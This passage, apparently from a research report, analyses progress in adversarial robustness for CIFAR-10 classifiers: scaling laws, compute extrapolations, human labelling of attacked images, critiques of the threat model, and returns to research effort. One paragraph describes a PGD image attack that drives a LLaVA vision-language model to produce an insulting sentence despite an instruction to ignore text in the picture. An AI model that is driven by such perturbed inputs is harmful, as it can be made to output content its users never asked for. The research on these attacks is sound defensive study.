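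Such a ranking depends on the options tested, and the group offered it only as a hypothesis about what had driven progress, but it fits the leaderboard. Scores varied widely with the choice of loss and with weight averaging when models didn't use generated images. Those choices mattered less, and network size mattered more, when they did.

For the scaling law, the group divided the range of compute into 19 equal bins, kept the best classifier in each, and fitted a power law:

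$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}.$$

The constant suggests that they counted FLOPs in large units, probably trillions. Otherwise a run of $10^{18}$ operations would score 77%, far above the best of the 320 classifiers, which reached 60.14%. The units cancel out when the formula compares two runs. Going from 60% to 70% multiplies the compute by

$$\left(\frac{70}{60}\right)^{1/0.01} \approx 5 \times 10^{6}.$$

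Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95, so it would rise by a factor of more than two million.

The figure of five million is much less certain than it looks, because the published exponent has only one significant digit. Any value from 0.005 to 0.015 rounds to 0.01:

| Exponent | Score after ten times the compute, starting from 60% | Compute needed to go from 60% to 70% |
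|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 60.7 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ times |
| 0.010 | 61.4 | $5 \times 10^{6}$ times |
| 0.015 | 62.1 | $3 \times 10^{4}$ times |

The fit is also loose. Its $R^2$ is 0.76, so the formula leaves about a quarter of the variation among the best classifiers unexplained. The runs spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, and over that range an exponent of 0.01 raises accuracy by less than three points. The group could not afford to repeat runs and gives no confidence intervals, so chance differences of a point or so could change the slope considerably.

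Debenedetti and colleagues designed one setup to match a WideResNet-70-16 for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58% robust accuracy, but they got 59.92%. They checked their code and settings and could not find the cause. By their formula, making up the missing 3.7 points would take almost 400 times the compute. Small details of a training recipe evidently matter as much as very large differences in compute, and a curve fitted to results from one recipe may not predict results from another well.

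### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how the loss depends on the network and on the number and quality of the images. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They rarely repeated an image during training, as is usual in scaling studies of language models. The 2023 study trained its networks on at most one million generated images and reused them many times.

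Their main formula takes the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022 and adds image quality. With $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of training images and $F$ for the images' FID score, where lower is better, it can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}.$$

The fit gave these constants:

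| Term | Scale | Exponent for size | Exponent for image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | $A = 6.69$ | $\alpha = 0.24$ | – |
| Number of images | $B = 9.89$ | $\beta = 0.23$ | $\zeta = -0.28$ |
| Remainder | $E = 0.48$ | – | $\epsilon = 0.16$ |

The $\epsilon$ in this formula has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.

A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. Only better images can shrink the third, which is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. The negative $\zeta$ makes the second term smaller for bad images, which means that adding more of them reduces the loss less.

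$L$ is the TRADES loss on the test images, with 40-step PGD as the attack. To turn it into robust accuracy, the group fitted a straight line to their own results:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

Accuracy under this attack runs about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

The images came from seven generators. Five were the same diffusion model, EDM, stopped after different numbers of noise-removal steps. The other two were PFGM++, a related kind of generator, and EDM with discriminator guidance. For each one, the formula gives a ceiling on robust accuracy, found by dropping the first two terms:

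| Generator | Steps | FID | Ceiling on robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | – |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 70 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 76 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 82 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 83 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 83 |
| EDM with discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 84 |
| Perfect images (hypothetical) | – | 0 | 90 |

The first row has no ceiling because the formula fits the worst images badly. The group left the results for the six-step EDM and PFGM++ out of the fit to test the formula, which predicted their losses well.

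### Counting the compute

To connect the formula to compute, the group needed the cost of a training run. For language models, a common rule is $\text{FLOPs} \approx 6ND$. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations, and an ordinary training step costs three forward passes. For their adversarial training of WideResNets, Bartoldson and colleagues found

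$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND,$$

which was within 1% of the true count in all of their runs.

The constant is so much larger for two reasons. Adversarial training with a 10-step attack takes nine times the compute of ordinary training, which turns 6 into 54. And a convolutional network uses each weight many times per image, once for every position where it applies the filter. A WideResNet's layers come in three groups, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions and hold weights in a ratio of about 1 to 4 to 16. On average, then, a weight acts at

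$$\frac{1 \times 1024 + 4 \times 256 + 16 \times 64}{1+4+16} \approx 146$$

positions, and 54 times 146 is about 7,900.

Once the compute is fixed, so is the product $ND$, and the only choice left is how to divide it between a bigger network and more images. Minimizing the loss gives

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.49}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.51},$$

so the two should grow at almost the same rate. With the worst images the balance shifts, and extra compute should go mostly into the network.

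### From the fit to the 73.71% classifier

By the formula, the previous record holder was too large and trained on too few images for the compute it used. That network, by Wang and colleagues, scored 70.69% with 267 million weights and about 100 million training images. For the same compute, the formula recommends roughly 90 million weights and 290 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues came close to these proportions with a 79-million-weight network that beat the old score using the same compute. They also matched the old score with 20% less compute. The proportions don't need to be exact, since halving the recommended network size requires only about 10% more compute if the trainer adds enough images to compensate.

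They then trained several classifiers near the recommended proportions with increasing budgets. The largest was a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights. It saw 500 million images, counting repeats, from the three best generators and the original training set. By the cost rule, it used

$$7822 \times (3.66 \times 10^{8}) \times (5 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs},$$

about seven times as much as the previous record holder, and it scored 73.71%.

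Putting its numbers into the loss formula, with an FID of 1.65, shows where its remaining loss comes from:

| Term | Loss |
|---|---|
| Network too small | 0.059 |
| Too few images | 0.075 |
| Remainder with these images | 0.561 |
| Total | 0.695 |

The total corresponds to a robust accuracy of 73.6% under PGD, about one percentage point below what the classifier probably achieves under that attack. The original photographs in the training mix may account for the difference. According to the formula, four fifths of the loss would remain no matter how large the network was or how many images of this quality it was trained on.

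This run also shows that the 2023 formula carries over poorly to a better training recipe. The WideResNet-70-16 that scored 59.92% in that study trained for 400 epochs, which at 50,000 images per epoch comes to about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. The 73.71% classifier used about 34 times as much. By the 2023 formula, the same improvement would have taken a billion times the compute, or nearly three million times if the starting point is the 63.58% that Gowal and colleagues reported. Both networks were WideResNets trained with TRADES, a 10-step attack and weight averaging. The main difference was that the later one had hundreds of millions of better images. The exponent of 0.01 therefore describes the effect of extra compute when the images stay the same. Researchers who can generate new images can improve accuracy with much less compute than the formula predicts.

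### The extrapolation to 10^30

The curve still flattens. With the best division of compute, the part of the loss that a larger run can remove falls by only 24% for every tenfold increase in compute. Halving the distance to the ceiling takes about 365 times the compute, and halving it again takes another 365 times. The fitted constants give these robust accuracies, in percent under PGD:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best existing generator | Perfect images |
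|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73 | 78 |
| $10^{23}$ | 78 | 83 |
| $10^{25}$ | 80 | 86 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 81 | 87 |
| $10^{30}$ | 83 | 89 |
| No limit | 84 | 90 |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human performance at about 90%, based on a small test in which they labelled attacked images themselves. They estimated that reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs, assuming an unlimited supply of perfect images. With the published constants, the formula gives 88.7% at $10^{30}$ FLOPs, about a point below its ceiling of 89.8%.

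The required compute depends heavily on the target score this close to the ceiling. By the formula, a score of 89% takes more than 50,000 times as much compute as a score of 87%. The figure of $10^{30}$ is best taken as a sign of how much compute the last few points require, since most of the gap would close with far less.

Better generated images would help more than almost any affordable amount of compute. Reaching 80% under PGD takes about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs with the best existing generator, nearly 5,000 times the compute of the record run. With perfect images it takes about $6 \times 10^{21}$, or four times the record run. Nobody has perfect images, and even an FID of zero would only show that generated and real images match in the statistics that FID compares. Still, the formula suggests that a specialist with a fixed budget should probably improve the generator before adding compute.

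### Whether 10^30 is impractical

Bartoldson and colleagues called the compute needed to reach human performance "impractically high". They estimated that it would take $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s, the AI training chips Nvidia introduced in 2022. That is 700 million times the compute of their own record run, which used less than a twentieth of what they estimate for Llama 7B, one of the smaller language models of 2023.

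Compared with the largest training runs, $10^{30}$ is less remote. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks computing in AI, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs. An extrapolation from there needs another factor of 2,000:

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 5} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}.$$

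Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to six each year (90% confidence interval). At that rate, the largest runs would reach $10^{30}$ FLOP 4.2 to 5.5 years after the release of Grok 4 in mid-2025, or around 2030.

The growth of data centres suggests a similar date. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, which would shorten 3,000 years to 50. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Bringing the 50 years down to one would take fewer than six more doublings, or a little over three years at that pace.

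Neither trend has to continue. Grok 4 was already the largest known model in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened for forecasts. It was still the largest in Epoch AI's summary a year later. Growth may have slowed, or developers may no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI also expects one easy source of growth to run out. About a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, but runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and frontier systems may reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced that third of the growth, reaching the factor of 2,000 would take about seven years.

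So "impractical" was a fair description for any research group in 2024, and it still is for academic groups. Industry may have enough compute for the training run by the early 2030s, but developers may not want to use the largest training run in the world to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. By the formula, the network would have two or three trillion weights, train on tens of trillions of images, and take a second or two on an H100 to classify a single image. If image generators did not improve, it would reach only about 83% robust accuracy.

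### How far to trust the curve

The runs behind the 2024 fit used between about $2 \times 10^{17}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, a range of three orders of magnitude. The record run used $1.4 \times 10^{21}$. Going from there to $10^{30}$ would span another nine orders of magnitude, three times the range of the original runs.

At such distances the answer depends on which formula one fits. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three. The simplest is a plain power law through the lowest loss at each level of compute. It has no remainder term, so it has no ceiling. The most elaborate lets bad images limit how much a larger dataset can help. All three give a predicted loss for $10^{25}$ FLOPs with images from PFGM++, which the group's line converts into robust accuracy:

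| Formula | Predicted loss at $10^{25}$ FLOPs | Robust accuracy (%) | Ceiling with perfect images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.50 | 88 | none |
| Main formula, with image quality | 0.61 | 80 | 90 |
| Formula with a limit from bad images | 0.63 | 79 | 87 |

The group considered the three sets of conclusions similar. They mostly agree on how to divide compute between network and images, but their predictions for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOPs differ by nearly ten points. The plain power law can't hold forever, since a loss that kept falling towards zero would imply accuracy above 100%. But it shows that the experiments alone don't establish a plateau near 90%. The plateau comes from choosing a formula in which some loss always remains, and estimating that remaining loss from runs that were still well above it. The agreement with the human estimate is some independent support, but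 it is only as reliable as the small test behind that estimate.

The conversion from loss to accuracy could also be wrong. It assumes a linear relationship, which fits the observed runs very well ($R^2 = 0.98$), but none of those runs came near 90% robust accuracy, and nobody knows whether the relationship stays linear that far up.

All of the networks were WideResNets, and all of the images belonged to CIFAR-10's ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues called for others to test the pattern with different networks and datasets, such as transformers on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the record WideResNet even though it was trained on images from an older generator. Transformers may therefore follow a different curve, but a single result is not enough to determine its slope.

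The most important assumption is that methods do not change. Every run used TRADES with the same weighting and a 10-step attack. The leaderboard's biggest gains came when researchers changed something that a fit would have held constant, above all the source of the images. A scaling law fitted in 2019 to networks trained on the original photographs would not have predicted those gains. The $10^{30}$ estimate is therefore a forecast of how much compute the methods of 2024 would need, and Bartoldson and colleagues presented it as an argument for finding more efficient ones.

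### Scaling studies since 2024

Later studies have looked at neighbouring questions without refitting the law for white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. The closest is by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 existing image models, which had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks did not use gradients and had no perturbation budget. Some laid geometric patterns over the picture, for example, and others added blur or noise or replaced the photograph with a drawing. The attacks' average success rate, in percent, followed

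$$\text{success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

A tenfold increase in training images thus went with a drop of about 3 points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in weights went with a drop of about 13 points. Models with more training images also tended to be larger, and this formula does not separate the two effects. Careful selection of the images seemed to matter more than their number. The best model, DINOv2-G, let 10.3% of attacks succeed, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. These results agree with the CIFAR-10 studies that returns to scale diminish and that image quality matters a lot. However, most of the models had no adversarial training and would probably have very little robustness to PGD, so these results can't be used to check the estimate of $10^{30}$.

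Another possibility is to use the compute when the model answers instead of when it trains. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* with models that take both images and text. The group, which includes Bartoldson and Kailkhura from the 2024 study, still considered CIFAR-10 unsolved and described scaling up existing adversarial training as "highly inefficient". Earlier work had found that longer reasoning made language models much harder to fool with text. Longer reasoning helped far less with attacked images, where the success rate against one OpenAI model fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest setting.

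McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model can't use reasoning to resist an attack if it misperceives the image. They compared three versions of a model called LLaVA, with no, some and extensive adversarial training. Each had to describe a picture while a PGD attack altered it to make the model produce an insulting sentence. The attack succeeded within 300 steps against the version without adversarial training, even with an explicit instruction to ignore text in the picture. For the version with the most adversarial training, the same instruction raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1, leaving the attack much further from success. Compute used at answering time seems to add to the robustness that adversarial training provides, so a developer would still need to do that training.

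Results for text classifiers are more encouraging. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training of Pythia language models of many sizes. He found that the compute needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grows with the number of weights, $N$, as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large needs about four times the compute to become equally robust, so this compute becomes a smaller share of what the original training used as models grow.

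Canale's paper is a single-author preprint, and its attack changes text, which has no equivalent of the 8/255 budget. Canale fixed a target success rate for the attack and increased the model size, while the CIFAR-10 studies examined how high robust accuracy can go. The text classifiers can hold the attack's success rate below 10%, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images.

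## How many of the remaining errors are errors of the test

RobustBench counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the original photograph's label. That is fair only if no permitted change can turn the photograph into a picture of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues checked the attacked images that their record-setting classifier got wrong and judged that more than a quarter no longer clearly showed the labeled object.

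### How an attack can change what an image shows

Even a budget of 8/255 can be enough for this, because an attacker can brighten one pixel by 8 steps and darken its neighbour by 8, creating or erasing an edge of 16 steps. A brown horse in front of a brown fence may differ from its background by little more than that. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, a leg or an ear may be two pixels across, and the attack can change every pixel at once. Bartoldson and colleagues saw attacks that altered edges, textures and colours in the important parts of the image.

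Attacks on robust networks are the most likely to change an image so that its original label is wrong. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile patterns, so an attack has to alter features closer to the ones people use. The test may therefore become less reliable as classifiers improve.

### The human study

The record classifier misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labelled both the attacked and original versions of these images. Working at home over several days, they chose from the ten classes on a web page and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

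An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't treat one unsure answer as enough because judges with low confidence were often right, sometimes by luck.

They called 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, "deceptive". For these, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. Some of the images had acquired features of birds, deer or dogs. The other invalid images were "ambiguous", with no clear object.

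The published accuracies come from adding the judges' correct answers to the classifier's. The human counts in this table are worked back from those accuracies:

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the test | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Images the classifier got right | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Further images the average human got right | 1,675 of 2,629 | 1,574 of 1,902 |
| Classifier's accuracy (%) | 73.71 | 79.49 |
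| Estimated human accuracy (%) | 90.46 | 96.46 |

For example, the human figure for all images is $(7371 + 1675)/10000$, and the classifier's figure for valid images is $7371/9273$.

Invalid images make up 27.7% of the classifier's errors. A classifier that got all the other images right would score 92.7% on the standard test, or more if it guessed some of the invalid ones correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues write that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, but that figure is the human error rate, which includes mistakes on images that the paper's rule counts as valid.

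Leaving out the invalid images raises both the classifier's accuracy and the estimated human accuracy by about 6 points, so the classifier stays 17 points behind. The invalid images explain why neither gets close to 100%, but not the gap between them.

### How reliable the human estimate is

There were only three judges, all from the team whose scaling law had predicted a plateau near 90%, and they knew which images had been attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and have put some of the images into an online quiz so that others can contribute to the estimate.

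The study assumed that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. Nobody checked this, and any mistakes on those images would lower the figure for human accuracy.

Some of the human errors had nothing to do with the attack. The judges' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, so they also mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative. These photographs were unusually hard, and the classifier's clean accuracy implies that it got 632 of them wrong without any attack. The attack therefore accounts for only about six of the 9.5 points by which the human estimate falls short of 100%. The estimate's close match with the fitted plateau is probably partly a coincidence.

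The attacks were also designed to fool the classifier rather than people. An attacker who could compute gradients through a person's visual system would presumably find more damaging changes, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that their figures don't describe how people would do under such an attack. The 90.46% is therefore not a robust accuracy in the sense used for classifiers, and human robust accuracy could be much lower.

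The count of 727 could be too high or too low. If an image showed nothing recognizable and all four judges guessed at random among ten classes, there would be a 5% chance that at least two were right and the image counted as valid. If they could narrow the choice to three animals, the chance would rise to 41%. On the other hand, the rule applies only to the attacked version, so a photograph that was unrecognizable before the attack also counts as invalid.

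Attacks on a different classifier would produce different images, so the 727 images can't simply be deleted from the benchmark for everyone. The 79.49% also shouldn't be compared with other classifiers' leaderboard scores unless people have judged the images that fooled those classifiers.

### Small changes that mislead people

Two earlier experiments with outside participants support the idea that small changes can affect human judgement. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring in the human eye, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. Participants saw each photograph for about 70 milliseconds and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

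People made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on the originals. To test whether the changes merely made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also added them upside down. The flipped changes were just as strong but no longer matched the picture, and they caused fewer mistakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, when shown an airplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, they chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance.

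The changes, at 32/255 or more, were visible, and people who viewed the images without a time limit were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues took this as evidence that the true class had not changed. They pointed out that if an attack fooled people even without a time limit, researchers would need something more authoritative than human labels to determine what the image showed. The judges in the CIFAR-10 study had no time limit. A classifier meant to match human perception can't be expected to label an image a horse just because it began as a photograph of one.

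*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides the stronger evidence. They altered ImageNet photographs, showed each one to online participants for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Each alteration had a Euclidean length of at most 30 over 150,528 pixel values. Alterations computed from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but with those computed from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

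People were harder to fool than the networks, typically needing changes about twice as large as a second robust network did. The attack budget was also larger than the one for CIFAR-10. If spread evenly, it would change each pixel value by about 20/255, compared with 8/255. The experiment shows that attacks on robust networks carry over to people, but not how often this happens at 8/255 on CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures.

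### Classifiers that ignore changes they should notice

Adversarial training can produce invalid images too. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the 10-step attack used in training made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. Such an image keeps the label "horse" during training, so the network learns to ignore a change that people would notice.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this failure on MNIST. They looked for an altered digit $x^*$ that people read differently from the original $x$ while the classifier's answer stays the same. With $f$ for the classifier's answer and $\mathcal{O}$ for the label people give, the conditions are

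$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \ne \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The usual test would count the classifier's unchanged answer as a success.

To make such images, the researchers took a digit, found the most similar digit of another class in the data after small shifts and rotations, and changed the first to look more like the second within the budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At a budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

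One of the classifiers was proven to be at least 87% accurate at this budget. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatic images but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed an unchanged label in cases where the label should have changed. All the robust classifiers tested did worse on these images than an undefended network.

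A budget of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, far more than the CIFAR-10 benchmark allows. Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to appear on harder datasets once researchers could train strongly robust networks on them. They cited earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The invalid images from 2024 suggest that this can also happen at 8/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid images, but a better measure of distance is unlikely to achieve this. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

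### Whether small changes are worth studying

A different objection is that real attackers don't behave like the attacker in the benchmark. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag.

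An attacker could also submit ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on record misclassifies 6.3% of them, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average, compared with 200 against the best ordinary classifier.

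Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He argued that an attacker cares less about how common errors are than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. He thought the right balance depends on how often an attacker is present. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the record holder makes fewer mistakes overall once an attacker who keeps to the benchmark's rules supplies more than about 7% of the images.

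Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small changes to images as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues found that it hadn't carried over. When they altered only the background of MNIST digits, leaving the digits easy to read, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified every image.

More recent critics object that the benchmark gives attackers too much power. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers test a model in isolation, while a real attacker has to get past the rest of the system first. One published attack they discuss, on hospital software that flags improper access to patients' records, assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the detection model, which would already be a serious security failure. Attacks that learn about a model by querying it also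 leave conspicuous traces, and Eykholt and colleagues show that simple monitoring can stop some of them early, though such a defence would not improve a model's score on RobustBench.

In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) accept that the standard attacker is too weak in one way, because the budget limits it to small changes, and too strong in another, because real attackers rarely control every pixel. They still defend robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and as a basis for resisting other kinds of change. Carlini and colleagues made a similar case in 2019, and also valued the test for a reason unrelated to security, because it measures a difference between people and machines that ordinary accuracy does not show.

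The case for a minimal requirement is convincing only where the label is still right. By the 2024 count, the record classifier fails on 1,902 images in which the judges could still recognize the labelled object, so the benchmark has plenty left to measure. For the other 727 failures, keeping the original answer could be a mistake.

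## How much work went in and what the returns say about effort

Researchers have written well over ten thousand papers on adversarial examples, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard still fails on a quarter of attacked images. These two facts don't show that the problem is unresponsive to work, because nobody has observed how far robust accuracy would have risen with less work or more.

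### Effort as a counterfactual

Effort-sensitivity is how much progress on a problem would change if people put more or less work into it. Let $R(w, z)$ be the record robust accuracy at some date. Here $w$ is the work done by robustness researchers, and $z$ is everything they get from elsewhere, such as image generators and faster chips. Doubling the work would then have added

$$R(2w, z) - R(w, z).$$

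We can observe only the second term. Comparing two dates doesn't solve the problem, because $w$ and $z$ both grew in between. The record rose by nearly 30 points from 2017 to 2024, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether robustness researchers caused all of the rise or very little of it.

The average return on work can also be very different from the marginal return, which is what the next piece of work adds. A single paper on adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers from almost zero to 44%. That gain raises the average for the whole field but can't be repeated, so a funder choosing between projects today needs to know the marginal return.

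A paper's contribution also isn't equal to the gain it reported. If Mądry and colleagues had not published in 2017, somebody else would probably have trained a network on PGD images before long, just as two groups independently published attacks on classifiers in 2013. Removing one paper from history would mostly delay its gain, but the effect of removing half of all papers is much harder to guess.

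### Counting the papers

The usual measure of effort in this field is a list of papers that Carlini maintained for years. A reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, links to a list of "1000+" papers. About four years after AutoAttack appeared, Carlini put the total at over 9,000 in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. That continuation had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

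| Date | Papers listed so far | CIFAR-10 record (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | more than 1,000 | 59.53 |
| about 2024 | more than 9,000 | 73.71 |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | 73.71 |
| September 2026 | about 16,500 | 73.71 |

The last row combines two lists that may use different standards. The Waseda group trained a program on the titles and abstracts, or similar text, of Carlini's entries and includes any new paper that the program rates at least 40% likely to belong. Slower growth since 2025 could therefore come from the change of method.

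These totals also overstate the work on making image classifiers robust. The August 2026 entries include papers on malicious instructions for robots, poisoned document collections, malware and the tracking of website visits. Even among papers strictly about adversarial examples, many propose attacks rather than defences. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints for their benchmark of broken defences. Their first filter kept just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples. A language model, told to err on the side of including too many, then picked out 1,652 of these, or about one in six, that might propose defences.

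Defence made up a much larger share of papers at the best-known, most selective conferences than in the literature as a whole, at least in the three years to 2021. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* counted more than 400 papers at six leading venues in that period. About 74% of those at machine-learning venues dealt with defence, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues.

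The Emerging Technology Observatory's *adversarial machine learning* page, which covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, lists 8,984 by authors in China (27% of the world total) and 6,064 by authors in the United States (18%). These shares imply a total of about 33,000, more than twice Carlini's count, presumably because the page uses a broader definition of the topic. Annual output doubled in China over the period and fell by 9% in the United States.

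Very little of this research came from industry. The ten most prolific companies listed on the page account for 836 articles, or about 2.5% of the total. Microsoft leads them with 140, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences alone has 545. Most of the work therefore came from universities and research institutes, which usually have less computing power than large technology companies. This matters because recent gains on the benchmark required a lot of computing power.

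### Points per paper

From June 2017 to late 2019, the record rose by 15.5 points while the list grew to about a thousand papers. From then until 2024, it rose by 14.2 points while the list grew by about 8,000. The gain per thousand papers therefore fell from about 15 points to 1.8. But the late-2019 count is given only as "1000+". If the list already held 2,000 papers by then, the gain per thousand fell from 7.7 points to 2.0. The decline was thus by a factor of between four and nine.

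A fall of this kind is normal. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity as the growth rate of a field's output divided by the number of researchers. It had fallen in almost every field they examined. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet chip density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring. A field with falling productivity may therefore still respond to effort, but it has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace.

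Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a more specific rule in 2014. In an area with many separate problems, he argued, returns tend to be logarithmic, so each doubling of total work brings about the same gain. This happens if people solve the easy problems first and the difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. With $W$ for the total number of papers, the rule is

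$$R = a + b \log_2 W.$$

Going from 1,000 papers to 9,000 takes 3.2 doublings, so the 14.2-point gain works out to about 4.5 points per doubling. For the earlier gain to fit the same curve, the list would have needed about 90 papers in June 2017, which is plausible for a topic three and a half years old. Extending the curve to September 2026 gives a record of 77.6%, but the leaderboard record has stayed at 73.71%. A transformer trained by Wu and colleagues, which is not on the leaderboard, reached 74.97%.

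The shortfall of three or four points is too small to refute the rule, since the starting count is so uncertain and nobody has submitted a classifier to the leaderboard since 2024. The average return over the whole period is about 1.8 points per thousand papers, but on the curve, the next thousand would add only about 0.4 points. On the same curve, half as many papers would have left robust accuracy only about 4.5 points lower.

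The rule fits this case poorly in one respect, since Cotton-Barratt had in mind areas with many different problems and CIFAR-10 robust accuracy is a single number. For one problem of unknown difficulty, the corresponding assumption is that each doubling of work has the same chance of solving it. Suppose someone had believed at the start that a solution would take between a hundred and a million papers, with equal probability for each doubling. After 10,000 papers without success, 6.6 doublings of the range remain, so the next one has a $1/6.6$, or about 15%, chance of bringing the solution. At 2,800 papers a year, that doubling would take three and a half years. Under this assumption, a long failure lowers the expected return on further work but doesn't bring it close to zero.

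The gains also arrived less evenly than smooth curves suggest. RobustBench entries are a narrower measure of effort, since each is a classifier that somebody trained to be robust and submitted for testing. The 44 entries up to 2020 raised the record by an average of 0.5 points each, the 40 entries of 2021 and 2022 by 0.02, and the 14 entries of 2023 and 2024 by 0.5 again. The main change between the last two periods was the image generator, so anyone who had estimated returns to effort from the 2021 and 2022 entries would have greatly underestimated them for the next two years.

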